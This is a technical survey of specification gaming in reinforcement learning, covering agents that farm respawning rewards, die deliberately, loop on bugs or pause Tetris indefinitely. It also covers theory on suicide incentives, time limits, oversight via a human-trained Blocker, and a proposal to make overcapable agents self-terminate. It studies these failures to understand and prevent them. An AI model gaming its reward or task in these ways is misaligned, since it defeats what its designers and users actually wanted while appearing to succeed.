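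An agent with a higher discount factor γ also has more reason to end the episode early, because it gives more weight to future penalties. With γ applied each second, a penalty of 0.1 per second that continues forever adds up to 0.1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the total is 1 point, which is less than the 1.1 points lost by crashing, so crashing can't be the better choice however low p is. At γ = 0.99 the total is 10 points, and crashing beats a 20-second chase when p is below about 0.087.

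### Death for an idealised agent

The pursuit game is small enough to work out by hand. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a similar result for agents that can face any computable environment. They start from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general reinforcement learner that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

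At each step the agent acts and receives a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. Some of the programs AIXI considers may stop without producing the next percept, and no algorithm can weed all of them out in advance. The probabilities of the possible percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

probability of death at step t = 1 − Σ (probability of each possible percept at step t).

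If the percepts that might follow an action have a total probability of 0.9, the action carries a 10 per cent risk of death. An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to, so it never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that, for any policy, dying has the same value as moving to a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of zero. This zero doesn't have to be written into the model, because it follows from adding up only the rewards that the agent receives.

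The two main theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. Both consider an action that leads to certain, immediate death, which has a value of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action has a negative value, so AIμ avoids death whenever some other action has a value above 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward shifts the range to between −1 and 0. If all the rewards are then strictly negative, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so AIμ chooses death. In an environment without death, the same subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour.

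The theorems allow an agent with positive rewards to risk death when the reward for doing so is large enough to outweigh the future rewards it could lose. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1 per step, and the dangerous one gives 2 but ends the interaction with probability one half each time. Rewards count half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If the dangerous action gave 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, making it the better choice.

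AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can do so only while alive. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and to one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. After it has survived 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world has fallen to about 11 per cent, even if that is the world it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes goes to zero, even if the true risk doesn't, though AIXI may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it.

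This part of the theory applies poorly to game-playing agents. Such an agent dies thousands of times during training, and after each death the learning algorithm adjusts the policy and starts a new episode, so it has ample evidence of how dying affects its reward. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from their models. The theorems also assume that agents already choose the best action, so they describe cases where death is the true optimum and don't cover a beginner stuck at a local one.

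Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be defined as death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. One way is to assume the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation is zero reward for ever, and the agent values everything as before. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, it is −1 at every step, so an action followed by nothing but missing probability looks as bad as possible and death is no longer attractive. In the two-action example, the lowest reward is 1, and the agent counts on at least that much after a termination. The dangerous policy is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe one, which it would choose if it treated termination as death.

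Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using this effect to guard against an agent becoming too capable. A designer could give the agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its own operation is a hard design problem.

### Imitating an expert with rewards of one sign

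The sign of the reward caused practical problems in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D, so the agent learns to act in ways that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's.

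Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward, including −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that they aren't interchangeable when episodes can end, because the usual implementations implicitly give zero reward after the end.

In their example, the expert goes from a start position to a middle position and then to the goal. Another agent goes back to the start once before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. A perfectly trained discriminator comparing the two would assign D = 1/2 to the step from start to middle, 2/3 to the step into the goal, and 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. With the positive formula and natural logarithms, the rewards for these steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route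 returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the step back the lowest score, but the formula can't make its reward negative, so the agent gains by going back and repeating the rewarded first step.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives a general condition under which an agent does at least as well by not finishing the task. It assumes a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert action and zero for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a correct one, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). Alternating is at least as good when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it returns almost 50 times as much as finishing.

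The sign of the reward alone can produce behaviour that looks skilled. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that the agent earned the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions. Jena and colleagues did the same with the negative formula in small grid worlds, so that every step brought the same penalty. In an empty room whose only exit was the goal, the agent reached the goal every time, since that was the only way to stop the penalties. In a room with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success, it succeeded in 38 per cent of the final test runs, whereas going to the nearest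 door would succeed in about a quarter.

A good score on a task like Hopper or the empty room is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from its expert. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair for detecting this problem. In both tasks, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or step into a third that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early will do well in the second task and badly in the first.

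To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator judge the ending too. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, to the expert's recorded runs as well as the agent's. The discriminator learns a reward rₐ for being there, and the last step of the episode now returns

r + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

instead of r alone. If the expert finishes quickly, its records contain many steps in the absorbing state, and the agent earns reward for getting there. If the expert never falls, an agent that has fallen is easy to tell apart from it, and falling becomes costly. The designers no longer need to know in advance which sign suits the task.

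Kostrikov and colleagues tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push it next to another one, using demonstrations people gave with a virtual-reality headset. With the positive formula and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The full method learned quickly. A formula that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D), also needed the absorbing state. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the clumsy agent from the demonstrators, so this formula makes nearly every reward negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

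Jena and colleagues disagree about the formula with both signs. They argue that it removes the bias without an absorbing state, because the discriminator can punish a wrong step as much as it rewards a correct one, which makes a loop unprofitable. They also object that the absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. At γ = 0.99, its reward counts 99 times as much as that of a single step, which can drown out the difference between a right ending and a wrong one. Their success rates are consistent with this:

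| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Never positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Only the last three tasks have wrong endings, and the absorbing state does worst in the room with four doors, where it succeeds about as often as a random choice would. The gap between the bottom row and the second is much less certain, since each figure comes from 60 recorded runs across three training runs, and in the room with four doors the gap is only two or three recorded runs. Jena and colleagues also tested their own version of the absorbing-state method, which uses a different learning algorithm from the original. All five tasks reward finishing, so they don't test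 whether the formula with both signs works in a task like Hopper, where Kostrikov and colleagues expect it to fail. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator and an agent that already follows the expert for most of the route, which is not how training begins.

The absorbing state also has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this state turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra software around the environment.

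### When the clock runs out

Most training episodes also stop at a time limit, which a learning algorithm may treat as a terminal state. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. After a step with reward r that leads to a state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the current estimate for s′. If s′ is terminal, no reward can follow it, so they use r alone. Using r alone when the time limit is reached wrongly sets the value of an ordinary state in the middle of the task to zero.

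If an agent earns 1 point per step, always sees the same screen and could continue forever, its true value with γ = 0.99 is 100. If the program resets the episode every 300 steps and treats the reset as an ending, the estimate settles at about 75, or about 34 with a limit of 50 steps. If the agent instead loses 1 point per step, the 50-step limit gives an estimate of about −34 when the true value is −100, so waiting looks much less harmful than it is.

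Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. Some limits are part of the task, as in a timed race. The agent then needs to know how much time is left, so they add the remaining time to its observations. Other limits only let researchers restart training from varied positions. In that case, the program should still add γV(s′) when time runs out and omit it only when the task itself ends.

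One experiment compared three ways of handling the time limit in a grid with a prize of 50 points in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move subtracted 1 point, and episodes lasted three steps. The ordinary agent always headed for the nearest prize, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent given the remaining time stayed put when both prizes were out of reach, which is the best policy for a three-step task, though it could look like stalling. The agent that treated the limit as only an interruption went for the prize of 50, which is the best policy if the task has no limit.

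When an agent knows the time limit, how much it loses by dying also depends on how much time is left. In another task from the same paper, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from an exit, and reaching the exit earns the only reward. Waiting moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80 per cent of the time but causes a crash, which ends the episode, 10 per cent of the time. With plenty of time left, there is little reason to take the risk. With nine steps left, a car that always waited would reach the exit about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one that always overtook would reach it about 13 per cent of the time. In Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, an agent that knew the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The dive gained some extra distance, and the agent lost nothing by falling because no rewards remained.

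That dive would be undesirable in a robot meant to keep moving. When Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit as an interruption, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that the same change significantly improved results for simulated walking robots, especially in two tasks where agents often reach the time limit. It adds that researchers often overlook or don't document how they handle time limits, which makes it hard to tell from a published score how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the reward and how much from the handling of the time limit.

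Handling time limits correctly doesn't fix a flawed reward. Hopper's reward includes a survival bonus, and an ordinary agent trained without discounting and without access to the time learned to stand still and collect it. Pardo and colleagues attribute the instability of such agents to the conflicting estimates that time limits produce. But if the bonus were large enough that standing still earned more reward than hopping, an agent with accurate estimates would stand still too.

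## Case reports: agents that repeat a rewarded event

Researchers have found agents repeating a rewarded event in many kinds of game, usually while studying something else. Most of the cases below are historical, dating from 2016 to 2024. The typical agent learned a single game, with no knowledge of what the game was about.

### A boat race without a finish

In *CoastRunners*, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. The game gives no points for progress. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

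The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its laps to reach the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

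OpenAI's post doesn't include a fix or an account of how the developers noticed the behavior, though it would have been obvious to anyone watching the boat. OpenAI suggests three approaches that might help: learning from recordings of human players, most of whom would try to finish the race; asking people to rate the agent's episodes; and training on many similar games, so that the agent learns the usual goal of a race. OpenAI warns that the third approach could also go wrong, because an agent trained on games where the penalty for driving off the road is small might act the same way in a setting where the penalty is large.

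*AI Finds A Way* argues that points for targets along a race route may sound like a sensible reward, but nobody can judge them without looking at the whole environment. It argues that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had stood in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. Suppose that a clean race takes three minutes and passes 30 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 300, and that every episode stops after three minutes. If three targets in a lagoon come back every 10 seconds, the agent can make 18 laps and earn 540 points. If they take 30 seconds to come back, it can make only six scoring laps and earns 180. Without discounting, the two strategies break even at 18 seconds. The reward function is the same in every case, so to predict the agent's behaviour, a designer would have to know how fast the targets return and whether a boat has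 room to turn around beside them.

OpenAI did not vary the layout or the timing, so this explanation of the real case is inferred rather than tested. The case does show that a reward chosen in good faith can make repeating a loop worth more than completing the task, and that a learning algorithm can find that loop. It involved only one agent in one game, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Shields that grow back

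The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a set of small battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted player controls the other side. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) state that the goal is to win as many battles as possible. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. But their default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, so that the agents have something to learn from before they can win.

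Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that absorb damage and recharge when the units aren't under attack. Samvelyan recalls in an account for *AI Finds A Way* that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss enemies. They repeatedly let the shields recover and then shot them down.

*SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight copy of the benchmark, reports that agents get 1 point for each point of health or shield they remove, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The environment then rescales the rewards so that they should total 20, although *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can push the total higher. In one scenario, the enemy has five Zealots, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points. The available total is 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory, or 1,000 points, so the environment divides every reward by 50. Winning then adds 4 and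 removing one full shield adds 1, so agents that remove five regenerated shields gain more from them than from winning.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recorded the effect in the same scenario, where the agents control three Stalkers. Stalkers can shoot from a distance, while Zealots have to come close, so the agents win by shooting, backing away and shooting again. After a short period of training, they won almost every battle. Later in the run, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The paper tentatively attributes this to the agents keeping enemies alive for their shields.

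This is better evidence than the *CoastRunners* report, because it measures the real goal as well as the reward. The agents had already learned to win, and further training made them worse at it, so incompetence can't explain the result. But the paper plots only an example of training in one scenario, and reports that the algorithm mastered all the other scenarios.

The default reward may have another flaw. *UneVEn* (2020) reports that it takes the absolute value of the change in the enemy's condition, so it is never negative, and suggests that agents may therefore be rewarded when an enemy's health goes up. If so, agents would be rewarded for both halves of the shield cycle. Without the absolute value, the rewards over a cycle would add up to zero before discounting, like those for the *Sonic* character's run to the right and back. *UneVEn* found that removing the absolute value improved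 results on some maps, but this doesn't show that less farming was the reason.

*AI Finds A Way* mentions that the benchmark's designers patched the shield exploit but gives no details. Since other researchers ran into it in 2021 and *SMAClite* described returns above 20 in 2023, the patch either did not fully remove the exploit or did not reach the version others were using. SMAC also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which leaves no repeatable event to farm, but the 2021 paper calls learning from it prohibitively hard in most of the scenarios.

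### Camping in NetHack

*NetHack* is a dungeon game, first released in 1987, in which death is permanent. To win, or "ascend", the player must go down through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition for programs to attempt this. The organisers ranked entries by ascensions, then median in-game score, then mean score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No program came close to ascending, so the score decided the ranking.

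Many teams pursued a high score at the expense of going deeper. *AI Finds A Way* describes high-scoring agents that stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there. The organisers found this pattern when they analysed records of up to 12,288 games per finalist. Two of the neural-network entries appeared to stay on the first level and leave it mainly by accident, for example by falling through a hole. A weak character that stays near the top is protected from dangerous monsters, but it also finds less food. Hambro and colleagues think this helps explain why so many characters starved.

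*AI Finds A Way* presents camping as something the agents learned, but Hambro and colleagues call the restriction intentional, and the three best entries overall were hand-written programs that did no learning. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. People therefore designed some of the farming, writing programs to suit the ranking rules. The case is good evidence that the score was a poor target, but weaker evidence of how reinforcement learning agents respond to it.

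Earlier agents trained on the score had gone deeper. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software used in the competition, reports that its agents reached dungeon level 5.4 on average when playing a monk, one of the easier characters. The competition rotated every program through a set of characters and ranked it by the median, which pushed teams to protect their weakest characters. That may be why staying near the surface became attractive.

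Score and success do go together at the top of the game, where human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points. But the winning program's median was 5,300, and at that level a program can raise its score considerably without getting any closer to the amulet. The 2020 paper had already questioned whether the score was enough to train an agent to win. Hambro and colleagues propose that future competitions record achievements along the way instead of the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as the reward, but also reports a separate progress measure because the score doesn't always follow progress toward winning.

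### Loops in Atari games

Farming can also be a bad way to earn points. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes agents trained on 61 Atari games. In some games, the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small, steady reward and spent the rest of training on it. In *Bank Heist*, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level, the agent took the same bonus over and over until the game timed out, and did not reach a good score.

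Toromanoff and colleagues saw "very similar" behaviour in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*. They don't describe the loop in *Elevator Action*, so it's unclear what the agent repeated. They also had no world record for that game to compare the agent's score with, so it's unclear how many points the agent lost by looping.

Their discussion of other failures suggests why an agent might stay in a poor loop. The learning algorithm limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice called reward clipping. In *Bowling*, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, because that produced more separate rewards. With clipping, training no longer maximises even the score, which is itself only a proxy for playing well. Weak exploration adds to the problem.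 In *Kangaroo*, the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. Clipping would have reduced a larger reward there to the same size as the easy ones.

Toromanoff and colleagues suggest handling large rewards better and exploring more systematically, but don't report trying either against the loops. They also recommend replacing the usual limit on playing time, often 30 minutes, with a rule that stops an episode after five minutes without reward. This rule deals with games that freeze because of a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the console. It wouldn't stop a farming agent, because each reward restarts the five minutes.

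Some loops depend on a bug. Each level of *Montezuma's Revenge* ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each before the game moves on to the next level. After a particular sequence of actions, the game never moves on and the gems keep appearing. *Go-Explore* (2019) encountered this bug, which was little known but already called the "treasure room curse".

Go-Explore stores the game states it reaches, returns to them, tries random actions from there and keeps the highest-scoring route to each state. Of 100 runs, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. This phase used no neural network. Random actions and a rule for keeping the highest score were enough to find the loop and keep it, which suggests that farming doesn't depend on any particular learning algorithm. The researchers removed the routes that triggered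 the bug and trained policies on the best remaining routes. These policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another loop in the same game, caused by a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level. If the character touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game uses up the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the character can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. The researchers wrote a check that recognises the room by comparing a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored images, so that their search can abandon a branch caught in the loop. Both repairs handle only one known bug each and would not detect a new one.

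### Watching the water in Pokémon

An agent can farm a reward that isn't based on points. In *Pokémon Red*, the player travels between towns, trains creatures and earns badges by beating opponents called gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge. In *AI Finds A Way*, Whidden describes how he began with a reward for novelty to encourage exploration. The program stored shrunken screen images and compared each new screen with them. If no stored image was similar enough, the agent received a reward and the program stored the new image.

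This worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Once outside, it stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that the area had animated water, flowers and people walking about, which together kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Each screen earned a reward only once, but there could be many of them. To use invented figures, if the water had eight frames, the flowers had five and two people could each stand in 20 places, one view would yield 16,000 different screens.

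Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ from the stored ones. The animations stopped earning reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Because the behaviour stopped after he changed one setting, this case offers stronger evidence of the cause than most of the others, but it rests on his recollection of a single project and includes no measurements. If the threshold were set too high, a new street would count as familiar. *AI Finds A Way* considers an agent that registers only whether flowers are present, not how they look. Such an agent couldn't exploit the animation, but it might find some other way to trigger the reward.

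### What the loops have in common

Every one of these rewards came from targets, shields, monsters, bonuses, gems or unfamiliar screens that kept renewing. Respawning objects are normal in games made for people, who stop collecting them when they get bored or want to see the next level. The reward function also placed no limit on how much an agent could collect from them. In SMAC, a battle is worth a total of 20 only if nothing grows back. *Montezuma's Revenge* had an accidental limit because the score counter rolls over after 1 million, which the standard Atari software reports as a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* (2020) removed this fault so that agents could learn to score more, but doing so also removed a penalty that would have made endless farming less rewarding.

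The intended goal was also usually harder or riskier to reach. A *NetHack* character that goes deeper meets stronger monsters, and the *Pokémon* agent would have had to walk to the next town. But the StarCraft agents abandoned a goal they could already reach. Killing the last enemy ends the supply of shields, just as finishing a race ends the supply of targets, so an agent that is already collecting steady rewards gives up further rewards by succeeding. The loop formula compares the single reward for finishing with the many small rewards for continuing.

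These conditions don't guarantee farming. The early *NetHack* agents could have stayed near the surface killing monsters for an unlimited score, but they went down several levels. The conditions were also identified by looking only at games where farming happened. To learn how much each condition contributes, researchers would need to also include games where the conditions hold but the agents finish the task, and to change one condition at a time.

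### When the score is the aim

In *Video Pinball*, another Atari game, this behaviour may not be a failure. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined a trained agent with heatmaps that show which parts of the screen most influence its choices. The agent ignored the paddles that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. It played entirely by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty for nudging too much. It steered the ball through a pipe at the top of the table four times, moved it to the left and then kept it bouncing through the pipe indefinitely.

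The researchers found this surprising, but it is hard to call it a failure, because pinball has no finish line and a player tries to keep the ball in play and score points. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the reported scores of several leading algorithms on this game are almost identical because their agents all reach the time limit.

One could defend the other agents in the same way. If the stated aim is a high score, an agent that finds an endless source of points is playing well, and people who object are changing the rules afterward. Human record-setters play some Atari games for hours to raise their scores. Hambro and colleagues write that the *NetHack* score generally corresponds to good play, and the teams that camped were competing under published rules.

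The defence fails if the score was meant to measure something else. OpenAI wanted to measure how well agents race, but its agent scored 20 per cent above the human average without ever finishing the race. Samvelyan and colleagues named win rate as their goal in the paper that set out the reward. The *NetHack* organisers put ascensions ahead of score in the ranking, and the two can differ widely, since some human experts try to ascend with as low a score as possible. In each case, the researchers had stated their purpose or built it into the rules before they saw what the agents did, so they weren't inventing a new aim to explain away a good result.

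There is no record that anyone wanted the pinball agent to learn to use the paddles. If no one did, it did the task by an unexpected method, and calling that farming would use the word too loosely. This defence doesn't apply to the *Bank Heist* agent in either case, because its loop was a poor way to score.

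## Case reports: agents that die, pause or end the game

An agent can also raise its score by losing lives. In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player runs from the Coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that earlier agents had found in this game. The agent gets Road Runner killed at a precise moment on Level 1 and earns more points than it would by going on to Level 2.

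### A death that repeats Level 1

Dying near the end of Level 1 increases the agent's score because the game then makes it repeat part of that level. The agent plays that stretch well, while Level 2 takes a long time to master. As an invented example, suppose the agent has three lives, the repeated stretch is worth 500 points, and a beginner collects 200 points on Level 2 before dying there. Taking all three lives to Level 2 would earn the agent 600 more points, while dying on purpose twice near the end of Level 1 and taking only the last life to Level 2 would earn it 1,200.

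A player who could collect 2,000 points per life on Level 2 would earn 6,000 by moving on with all three lives, but only 3,000 by dying twice on Level 1 first. The agent may never get that good at Level 2, because it spends most of its lives on Level 1 and gets little practice. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

The exploit combines early ending with repetition. The agent cuts a life short because continuing would earn fewer points, then gains extra points by replaying an easy stretch in the same episode. The *Road Runner* entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such behaviour, instead states that the agent kills itself "to avoid losing in level 2". In Saunders and colleagues' account, there is no loss to avoid, because Level 2 would still add points, only fewer. The reason affects the choice of remedy.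 A survival bonus discourages an agent from dying to escape penalties, but it could reinforce this exploit if the agent survives longer on Level 1 than on Level 2.

### A human who blocks the fatal move

Saunders and colleagues used three Atari games to test whether an agent can learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake, even during training. An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on Level 1 in *Road Runner*.

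Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about four and a half hours per game, an overseer watched an untrained agent play at reduced speed. Whenever the agent chose an action that was about to cause the catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. The researchers set it to block in doubtful cases, accepting many unnecessary blocks to avoid letting a catastrophe through.

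Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, the *Pong* and *Space Invaders* agents caused none and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, which was less effective. In *Road Runner* they made the penalty much larger than the best return an agent had achieved, so that no exploit that involved dying could be worthwhile. The agent kept dying anyway, and at times it got stuck in a policy of dying quickly and incurring large penalties. These deaths lowered the return, so they weren't farming.

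Saunders and colleagues traced the same problem in *Pong* to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving the penalty for going there, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after mastering the game, the agent tried the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. The rate fell to about once in 300 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also took only its most probable action.

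The failure of the first *Road Runner* Blocker is the best evidence that dying on Level 1 increased the agent's reward. Deaths were rare for 16 million frames, apart from a few spikes. The agent's reward fell during those spikes, so the researchers didn't count them as the exploit. Then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Lack of skill alone wouldn't explain why the agent kept going to the same corner to die. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

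The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames in the Blocker's 20,000-frame training set. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. In *Pong*, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering it. A paddle near the bottom of the screen is easier to recognise than the many places where Road Runner can die.

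Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple product:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In *Pong*, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That comes to about 4.4 hours of oversight. The time was short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes so often. If the agent had attempted one only once in 100,000 observations, as it did later in training, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

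A catastrophe that occurs late in a game also takes a lot of labour to learn about. Watching a *Road Runner* agent until it reached Level 2 would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges to fall from. The researchers estimate that watching them would take at least a year.

### A life lost and a life won

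In another Atari game, *Q\*bert*, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on it with an evolution strategy. The method makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, plays one episode with each, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. It doesn't discount rewards. The researchers let an episode continue after the character lost a life, to allow strategies that span several lives.

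One agent learned to collect some points at the beginning and then stop trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the enemy's death earned it enough points for an extra one. The agent repeated this cycle over and over.

The loop depends on that extra life. An agent that has n lives to lose and regains a fraction f of a life each time it dies can die n/(1 − f) times. With four lives, it can die four times if it regains nothing and eight times if it regains half a life per death. If it regains a whole life each time, it can continue until the episode's limit of 25,000 steps.

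Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this behaviour from a video and don't report the loop's score, so it isn't clear whether the agent would have earned more by finishing the level. The incentive is clearer, because the score can't fall when the character dies and the agent has a way to replace the life.

Another agent found a bug that earned it far more points and didn't require it to die. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers don't know, the game didn't advance to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the agent quickly gained close to a million points before the time limit.

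The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. The best of the three main training runs averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. These figures fit about eight games near a million points and 22 low scores, so hardly any game scored near the average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

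### A planner that spends lives freely

A program can sacrifice lives without learning by trial and error. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games by searching ahead. Murphy presented it at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, but the program is real.

The program starts from a short recording of a person playing. It looks for numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the character's position, and treats a rise as progress. It can also combine numbers in order of importance, so that World 2-1 counts as further than World 1-4. It keeps 40 sequences of future button presses, some more than 13 seconds long, tests them on saved copies of the game, and commits to the most promising sixth of a second of input. It can therefore test what happens after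 a death before committing to the moves that cause it.

Murphy reports that the program wasted its lives at first in *Bubble Bobble*, a game in which a dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles. He calls this a common theme in games where the character returns quickly after dying, and writes that to the program, dying "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner". The list's entry states more definitely that the program died deliberately to teleport to the respawn point. Murphy's remark is an interpretation, and he doesn't measure whether the corner offered better prospects than the place where the character died. But the program became careful on its last life, which suggests that the earlier deaths weren't just due to clumsiness.

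Some of its deaths gained even less. After finishing World 1-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, the program immediately jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy thinks this was the best future it had found, because the death sent Mario back only one screen, the objective did not include the number of lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. In *Pac-Man*, the program reached a point where no planned future came near the remaining dots, and it ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left.

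In *Tetris*, the program placed pieces badly and never completed a line, perhaps because each piece earned a few points as soon as it landed. It avoided losing by pausing the game just before the piece that would have ended it and never resuming.

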